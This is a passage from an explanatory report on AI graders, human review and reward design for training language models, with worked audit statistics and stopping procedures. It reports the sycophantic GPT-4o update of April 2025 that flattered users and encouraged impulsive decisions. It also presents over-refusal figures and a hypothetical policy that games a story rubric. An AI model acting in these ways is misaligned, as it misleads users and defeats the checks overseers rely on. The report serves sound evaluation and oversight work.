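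Two studies from October 2026 suggest that the problem hasn't gone away in newer models. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) had language models read records of an AI agent's work and name the step where it went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges gave exactly the same answer on 52 of 57 records, while the best pair from different lines of models, GPT-5.5 and o3, did so on 21. In a second set of records, the GPT-6 judges both reported a mistake in all 10 runs that had succeeded, while GPT-5.5 and o3 each did so in only 3. A developer who treated the GPT-6 judges' agreement as confirmation would have been wrong about those 10 runs. A model's name is also a poor guide to its independence, because another model in the GPT-6 line, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with GPT-5.5 more often than with GPT-6.1 Sol.

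Larger panels have the same limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so on some questions they outvoted the models that were right.

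Graders don't share every weakness. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* found that rewording the policy changed different graders' verdicts on mostly different items. For every pair of graders, both verdicts changed on less than 20% of the items where at least one changed. A panel of graders could therefore reduce errors caused by a policy's wording, while doing much less about a misconception that most models have learned.

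### People who trust the grader too much

Human review of the grader's decisions is the usual safeguard against these problems, but it is weaker than it appears because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested whether AI suggestions influence people's labels on a task that requires interpretation. Crowdworkers read excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, and chose from 20 labels, such as mistrust or the influence of family. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. Groups that didn't see GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the labels it had suggested for the same excerpts. Groups that saw the suggestions chose between 81% and 87% of them. The effect was about as strong when the screen stated that the suggestions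 came from AI.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Groups without suggestions applied the label for people who based their vaccination decisions on data to 4 excerpts, while groups with suggestions applied it to 19. Annotators felt more confident with suggestions but didn't work any faster.

Showing people a grader's suggestions before they label can make the grader look much better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels of people working alone and 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same. Some of the rise may be legitimate, if the suggestions reminded people of labels they had overlooked, but the study had no independent standard to check this. A developer can avoid this uncertainty by having people label a gold set before they see the grader's verdicts. In this respect, OpenAI's approach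 of correcting the grader's instructions against labels that people had made themselves is safer than asking people to approve the grader's labels.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The task had right answers, and the researchers had written the figures themselves and planted errors in them. Participants caught 82% of misspelled numbers and about 77% of numbers taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions.

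If safety reviewers behave the same way, they will notice when a grader has missed an apology, but will often accept its verdict when the grader has misunderstood the policy. Safety reviewers usually have more training than these participants, who received £1.95 for ten tables. The cases reviewers judge are also less clear-cut.

Two obvious remedies, paying a bonus to the most accurate participants and showing people three wrong suggestions at the start, had no consistent effect. Participants rejected fewer suggestions when they had to supply the right figure after rejecting one. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they rejected fewer correct suggestions as well as fewer wrong ones. Still, a developer who requires a written justification for overruling a grader, but not for agreeing with it, should expect reviewers to overrule it less.

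Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more than their incentives. Those who were sceptical of it caught more errors than those who liked it, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. A team that reviews AI grades may therefore do better with some sceptics on it.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends testing reviewers by planting wrong labels among the ones they check. Developers can also use the results to estimate how many real errors get through. Suppose a developer plants 50 wrong labels and the reviewers catch 20, or 40%. If they also correct 60 of the grader's own errors, the grader probably made about 150, and about 90 remain. The estimate is only good if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Beck and colleagues' results suggest that planting simple errors would make reviewers look far more alert than they are.

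### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Automated tests and human ratings both failed when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

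The update combined several changes that had looked good separately. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

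A small change in how reward signals are weighted can reverse which answer training rewards. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 30% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.68 to 0.62. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.64.

OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test also gave good results, because the users who tried the model liked it. That test relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up rating that OpenAI had just added to the training reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a problem with those ratings. Using the same grader for training and evaluation creates the same difficulty,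 though in this case the weakness that training and evaluation shared was in human judgement.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update and later called this the wrong decision.

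The episode is evidence against relying on automated tests alone, since they can miss faults they weren't designed to detect. It is equally strong evidence against treating any human feedback as a safeguard, since the small number of users who tried the new version in the A/B test liked it, while some expert testers had doubts. Neither post specifies whether people or AI graders supplied the main reward signal, so the episode provides little evidence about AI graders in particular.

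It is also a single case, which the company described after the outcome was known. To judge how much weight testers' impressions deserve, we would need to know how often they had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If they doubted half of all updates, acting on every doubt would block many good updates, and this correct warning would be weaker evidence that their impressions are reliable.

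### What people still decide

In OpenAI's 2025 account, people wrote the policy, tested the model by hand and approved the launch. They also decided how to weight the reward signals, which caused much of the trouble with GPT-4o. Much of the work left to people comes before or after training. Developers have handed over to AI the judgements made thousands of times during training, which shape the model most directly.

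How much safety judgement to give an AI grader depends on what happens when the grader is wrong. If it misjudges whether a refusal contains an apology, the model becomes slightly awkward, and anyone who reads a few dozen refusals will notice. A mistake about whether an answer gives useful help to someone planning an attack could be serious, and only a person with the right expertise would recognise it. Human labels are therefore most needed in the second kind of case, where they are also most expensive.

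This expertise matters in psychological safety. *aipsy-judge* (2026) screened seven open models as graders of how safely a chatbot treats users' mental health, and six failed. Three, including Llama 3.1 8B, often couldn't produce a score in the required format. The other three could, but they gave nearly every answer 4 or 5 out of 5. Qwen3-14B caught 2% of the safety failures, and Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 caught none. A developer using any of these three would have seen an almost perfect safety record. These models are small and larger ones may do better, but the researchers also had reservations about the leading commercial graders. They built a specialised grader and had psychologists correct it.

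OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its approval process. The promise gives more authority to the people who test a model before release, but OpenAI didn't specify in its post how strong their doubts must be or who can overrule them.

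## Combining AI grading with human feedback

When OpenAI announced rule-based rewards, it recommended combining the rules with human feedback for both essays and safety. A developer who follows this advice has to decide how to spend a limited budget for human labels. People can judge the qualities that rules describe badly, settle the cases where AI graders are unsure, write the criteria that the graders apply, or check a random sample of their verdicts.

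### Rules for some qualities, human preferences for the rest

OpenAI gives the example of an essay for which a rule forbids slang and human feedback covers overall coherence. Rule-based rewards already allow this, because they add weighted rule scores to the score of a reward model trained on people's choices. Suppose the reward model gives a slangy version of the bear story 1.4 and a plain version 1.1, and the rule takes off 0.5 for slang. The plain version then scores higher, 1.1 to 0.9. If the slangy version had a much better plot and the reward model gave it 1.8, it would score higher despite the penalty, 1.3 to 1.1. OpenAI fits the weights so that the rules change the total no more than necessary, so the reward model can still reward good style.

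Mu and colleagues left essays and other subjective tasks to future work, so the evidence comes from safety training. They added the same rules to three reward models and trained a medium-sized policy model with each combination. One reward model had learned only from helpfulness comparisons, another also from human safety labels, and the third from outdated safety labels. Two headings in their appendix appear to be reversed, so the table here swaps them.

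| Reward model | Rules added | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | Refusals in the ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only | No | 84.9% | 95.6% | 0.0% |
| Helpful-only | Yes | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Human safety data | No | 99.3% | 75.3% | 93.8% |
| Human safety data | Yes | 96.2% | 91.7% | 83.5% |
| Outdated safety data | No | 80.1% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Outdated safety data | Yes | 90.8% | 97.9% | 75.2% |

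Mu and colleagues report that the rules cut over-refusals by 16% with the human safety data and by 10% with the outdated data. The table supports only one of these figures, and which one depends on whether its printed headings are right. If they are, the 10% figure holds and the 16% figure doesn't. If the headings were swapped by mistake, the 16% figure holds, since refusals of safe requests fell from 24.7% to 8.3% with the human safety data. With the outdated data, they fell only from 3.2% to 2.1%, and the gain of about 10 points was in safety. Swapped headings are more plausible because they agree with the results for large models, where training on human safety data also produced very few unsafe answers and many needless refusals.

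On that reading, the rules mostly corrected whichever fault the reward model had, making the overcautious model more useful and the lax one safer. But the overcautious model's share of unsafe answers also rose, from 0.7% to 3.8%.

Human safety labels added little once the rules were in place. With rules, the helpful-only reward model and the one trained on human safety data differed by about two points on safety and on over-refusal, which is within the margin of error. The human labels made a larger difference to the style of refusals, about seven points. A developer with good rules might get more from spending the safety-labelling budget elsewhere, though this is one experiment.

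The researchers also set the weights by hand, giving an ideal answer 1, an acceptable one 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3, and one with forbidden content −1. The model trained with these weights refused 9.7% of safe requests, compared with 6.3% for the fitted weights. Multiplying the hand-set weights by ten raised refusals of safe requests to 12.3%, but the rate of unsafe answers was 1.4%, compared with 5.5% for the fitted weights. A developer who cares much more about unsafe answers than about needless refusals might prefer the scaled hand-set weights.

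For creative work, the developer has to decide in advance which qualities the rules should cover. A ban on slang would also penalise a character such as a seal who talks like a dock worker, even if readers love the seal. Rules also don't correct faults in the reward model that they don't cover. For example, a reward model trained on the Reddit votes behind *LitBench* without the correction for length would favour longer stories, regardless of any rule about slang.

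### Sending people the difficult cases

Many pairs of answers are easy to compare, and paying people to label them is wasteful if an AI grader gets them right. In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested a way to find the pairs that do need human labels. GPT-4o labelled every pair, and the researchers trained a reward model on its labels. For each pair, they then subtracted the reward model's score for the answer GPT-4o rejected from its score for the answer GPT-4o preferred. A large positive difference means that the label fits the pattern of the rest, while a small or negative one suggests a mistake.

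People labelled pairs from the doubtful end of the list. At the very bottom, where the reward model strongly contradicted GPT-4o, the researchers reversed GPT-4o's label without human review. They trained the next reward model on the human labels, each included several times, and the GPT-4o labels with the largest gaps, then repeated the process.

On a dataset of conversations, people labelled 6% of the pairs, and accuracy on separate test pairs rose from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. On summaries of Reddit posts, people labelled 7%, and accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0%. On the conversations, each human label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a label on a randomly chosen pair did, and on the summaries 5.3 times as much. After five rounds without any human labels, accuracy was still about 75%.

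The 89.6% is surprisingly high. Even a perfect model of people's shared taste would match only about 84% of labels as noisy as those of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors, so the test pairs were probably clearer than usual. Xu and colleagues also trained chat models on the different sets of labels and compared each with the same baseline. On the conversations, the model trained on the targeted labels won 58.1% of comparisons, the one trained entirely on human labels 55.7%, and the one trained on AI labels 49.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged those comparisons, so they don't show which model people would prefer.

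Sending only uncertain comparisons to people can't catch a mistake that the AI grader makes confidently and consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers longer answers, a reward model trained on its labels learns the same preference and scores the longer answer much higher. The large gap makes the wrong labels look reliable, so they go into the next round of training without human review. Using several graders and sending their disagreements to people has the same weakness when the graders share a mistake.

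Xu and colleagues had people check some of the confident labels, amounting to less than 0.1% of the data. With 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 checks. If 5% of the confident labels were wrong, people would find about five errors, and 95% agreement would look reassuring. But if the wrong labels all favoured longer answers, training would still teach the model to write longer ones.

A grader's stated confidence is a poor guide to which cases need human review. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, had GPT-5.6-terra predict the rolls of 500 biased three-sided dice from written descriptions. The model's stated confidence averaged 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information about the bias, and 14.8 when the description was informative enough to make its predictions almost perfect. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM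 Judgement* (2026) accepted GPT-4's verdicts only above a confidence threshold that should have given 85% agreement with people. On two of the four datasets, the accepted verdicts did not reach that level in any run.

Even when a grader's uncertainty is measured accurately, using it to choose cases for human review can pick the wrong ones. Suppose a grader gives each of two endings for the bear story a 50% chance of being the readers' favourite. Readers may be evenly split, or the grader may lack useful information about what they like. Another human label would help only in the second case, but the grader's probability is 50% in both.

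Lail separates them by treating the grader's prediction as worth a certain number of human labels. If a prediction of 60% for ending A is worth five labels, it counts as three votes for A and two for B. If four readers then all choose B, the totals become three for A and six for B, and the estimate for B becomes 67%. The fewer total votes a pair has, the more another label can change the estimate.

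Lail tested this on pairs of sentences for which 100 people had judged whether one followed from the other. Sending people the 10% of items this method chose removed 15.0 units of error, compared with 8.2 when he ranked items by total uncertainty. Choosing the items that had received the fewest labels at that point removed 14.3 units, so a developer can start with that rule, which needs no statistical model. Lail works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation, but this result doesn't favour a complicated product.

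How many cases to send to human reviewers also depends on the cost of a mistake. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a content moderation grader would be wrong, then weighed the cost of a mistake against the cost of human review. They estimated the cost of a mistake from the business lost when customers leave, and a review cost about 64% as much. Missing a dangerous answer could cost far more. If it costs 1,000 times as much as a review, people should review every verdict with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and current confidence estimates are unlikely to be that precise. For the most dangerous categories, a developer should instead route cases by subject and have people read all of them.

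Bachar and colleagues also let the grader answer that it lacked evidence or that the policy didn't cover the case. They send cases with missing evidence to senior reviewers and revise the policy where the grader reports gaps. These reports partly replace the warning that a developer used to get when annotators interpreted a rule differently. For factual questions, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) adds a web search before an unsure grader passes the case to a person.

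### Experts who write and revise the criteria

Experts can cover more answers by writing criteria than by grading answers themselves, because a grader can apply each criterion to any number of answers. For HealthBench, OpenAI had 262 physicians write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations, or about ten per conversation. At that rate, Gunjal and colleagues would have needed nearly 400,000 criteria for their training prompts, which helps explain why they had a model write them. Experts would spend less time if a model drafted the criteria and they corrected a sample, then rewrote the model's instructions for drafting the rest.

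*Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did not use experts. GPT-4 wrote 400 safety rules, and the researchers kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of answers, they chose five rules that were relevant to the prompt and on which the two answers differed most. An AI judge scored both answers on those rules, and the answer with the higher average became the preferred one.

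In January 2025 the resulting reward model had the best safety score on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. The selection method would also suit rules written by experts, because the list can be long without the grader having to apply every rule to every answer. However, the five selected rules can only come from that list, and a leaderboard score gives little idea of which rules are missing from it.

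Experts also can't foresee how a model will exploit their criteria, so they need to revise them during training. In the bear story, one criterion might be that the friendship develops over the plot. After some training, the highest-scoring stories might all include a speech in which the seal explains what friendship means. An editor who read 20 of them would notice, and could add the criterion that the animals show their friendship through their actions and no character explains it. The developer should then apply the new criterion to 50 stories that readers have praised. If many of them fail, the criterion is too strict.

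### Auditing a random sample

To find out how often a grader is wrong, people have to check randomly chosen answers, including ones the grader passed confidently. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines a few human labels with many machine labels. For example, a grader might read 10,000 of a model's answers and mark 4% as unsafe, and people might then check another 500 random answers without seeing the grader's verdicts.

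| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: unsafe | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Grader: safe | 14 | 466 | 480 |
| Total | 30 | 470 | 500 |

The grader missed 14 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 4 safe ones. Its rate on these 500 was 4% and the people's rate was 6%, so its figure is 2 points too low. The method subtracts this error from the rate on the large set:

corrected rate = 4% − (4% − 6%) = 6%

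If the grader had marked 5% of the large set as unsafe, the corrected rate would be 7%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, give the variance of this estimate, which measures how much it would change with a different sample:

variance = p(1 − p)/n + v/m

Here p is the share of the n answers in the large set that the grader marked unsafe, m is the number of answers people checked, and v is the variance of the difference between the grader's verdict and the people's. That difference is −1 for each missed answer, +1 for each false alarm and 0 otherwise, so v is 18/500 − 0.02² = 0.0356:

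variance = 0.04 × 0.96/10,000 + 0.0356/500 ≈ 0.000075

The standard error is 0.87 percentage points, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.7 points. The 500 human verdicts on their own would also give an estimate of 6%, but with a margin of 2.1 points. Without the grader, people would have to check about 750 answers to reduce the margin to 1.7 points.

Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample, so another million grader verdicts would hardly change the margin, while another 500 human checks would reduce it to 1.2 points. A bad grader can make the estimate worse. If only 6 of the 20 answers the grader flagged had been among the 30 that people flagged, the margin would be 2.4 points, wider than for the human sample alone. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this by giving the grader less weight when it predicts people's verdicts badly.

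*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that the method can do worse than using human labels alone when there are very few labels. The paper's software therefore doesn't report corrected results from fewer than 15 human labels.

The audit has to include answers that the grader passed. If people checked only the 20 flagged answers, they would find the 4 false alarms and none of the 14 misses, and the developer would lower the estimate to 3.2%. People can still check more of one kind of answer, as long as the developer sets each answer's chance of selection and weights the results to match, so that an answer with a 1 in 10 chance counts ten times.

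The number of answers people need to check depends on how well the grader predicts their ratings. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives a formula for calculating it. Suppose an audit needs to be as precise as 200 human ratings, and the grader's scores explain 70% of the variation in people's ratings. If the grader scores 2,000 answers, people need to rate only 65 of them. Adding more grader scores can't reduce this below 60, which is 200 × (1 − 0.7). The safety grader in the example explains only about 40% of the variation, so it saves people less work.

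People should check more answers of the kinds where the grader predicts human ratings poorly. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and a grader ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 on weighted kappa across 21 dimensions. In one of Kim's own examples, the grader explains 80% of the variation in human ratings in one group of 500 answers and 30% in another. The audit with the fewest human ratings takes 33 from the first group and 61 from the second, or 94 in total. Sampling both groups equally would take about 101, so the reduction is modest.

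*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that uneven performance can bias an evaluation or make it unstable. The problem is bigger when a developer reports only the overall rate, because a grader could be accurate on hate speech and poor on self-harm, and the average would hide the difference. But if the developer splits 500 checks evenly across ten policy categories, each category gets only 50, and a rate of 6% then has a margin of error of nearly 7 percentage points. The developer needs a larger sample in any category where an error would be serious.

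The correction changes the rate but not the individual verdicts. In the example, the grader passed about 280 unsafe answers among the 10,000 answers, and nobody knows which ones they are. If the grader's verdicts are also the training reward, the policy model still receives a reward for those answers.

### Checking the people

All these methods use people's verdicts as the standard, but people make mistakes too. According to *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026), inconsistent and noisy feedback is especially common in subjective tasks. The margin in the audit doesn't include this kind of error.

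False alarms by human reviewers matter most when unsafe answers are rare. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of unsafe answers and wrongly flag 1% of safe ones. If 6% of answers are unsafe, they will report about 6.3%. If only 0.5% are unsafe, they will report about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate, and most of the answers they flag will be safe.

In safety grading, a second reviewer should judge every flagged answer and a random sample of the others, without seeing the first verdict. When the two disagree, someone who knows the policy well should decide which reviewer was right or whether the policy is unclear. The developer can also include answers with known faults and count how many the reviewers catch.

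For stories, disagreement may reflect taste rather than error, so the developer should instead test readers for the same biases as an AI grader. If readers see a tenth of the pairs again in the opposite order, how often they change their choice shows how noisy their judgements are. To help check whether length affects them, the developer can compare how often they choose the longer story overall with how often they choose it when both stories are about the same length.

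A change of reviewers can also look like a change in the model. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of executive decisions marked by experts, acknowledges that another group of evaluators would have produced different scores, and that newer models are hard to add because an organisation loses access to its experts over time. If each new group marks the same 100 old answers, the developer can tell whether lower scores come from stricter reviewers or a worse model.

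### A procedure for stories

A children's publisher might want a model that writes stories like the one about the bear. An AI grader can check things that have clear answers, such as whether the story follows the request, keeps to the length and avoids listed clichés. The rest of the reward should come from a reward model trained on parents' and children's choices between pairs of stories. The reward should not include the AI grader's overall judgement of quality, because such judgements have often been little better than guessing at predicting readers' choices between AI texts.

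Before training starts, the reward model has to predict readers' choices on new pairs of stories about as well as one reader predicts another's. If it can't, the publisher should train the writing model to imitate good stories instead.

During training, the publisher should save a version of the model at regular intervals and have readers compare each one with the version before it. For each check, readers choose one story from each of 200 pairs, without knowing which version wrote which. Both stories in a pair are written to the same prompt. An editor also reads ten stories written to a single prompt, side by side, because repeated endings don't show up in a single pair.

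Training should stop if the reward is still rising but the newer version wins fewer than half of the pairs at two checks in a row. The publisher should then go back to the last version that readers preferred to the one before it. If readers really preferred the newer version 55% of the time, it would win fewer than half of 200 pairs in about 7% of checks, and twice in a row less than 1% of the time. Training should also stop if the ten stories are clearly more alike than ten from the starting model. These thresholds are a matter of judgement, and a publisher with more readers could set stricter ones.

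### A procedure for a safety policy

People should write the policy and label a gold set before they see any of the grader's verdicts. They should also set in advance the highest acceptable rates of unsafe answers and of refusals to safe requests. The grader can then check the form of refusals and look for forbidden content in every answer during training.

For each saved version of the model, people check 500 random answers and use the results to correct the grader's estimates of how often the model gives unsafe answers and how often it refuses safe requests, as in the worked example. A random sample will contain few answers to the most dangerous requests, so experts in subjects such as weapons and self-harm should also write requests about them and read every answer, whatever the grader's verdict.

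The developer should stop training after even one confirmed answer that would help someone cause serious harm, and resume only after finding out why the reward allowed it. Training should also stop if the margin of error for either corrected rate extends above that rate's limit. If the limit for unsafe answers were 7%, training would stop at the 6% in the example, because the true rate could be as high as 7.7%.

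A widening gap between the grader's results and people's is another reason to stop training. Suppose the grader marks 4% of answers as unsafe at one check and 2% at the next, while people find 6% both times. The model's score may have improved only because more of its unsafe answers are now of a kind that the grader misses. With samples of 500 answers, a 2-point change could still be due to chance, so the developer should pause training and have people check more answers before deciding whether to stop.

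The developer can also use the labels from these audits to correct the grader's instructions. The next audit then needs labels for new answers, because the grader will look more accurate than it is on answers that helped to tune it.
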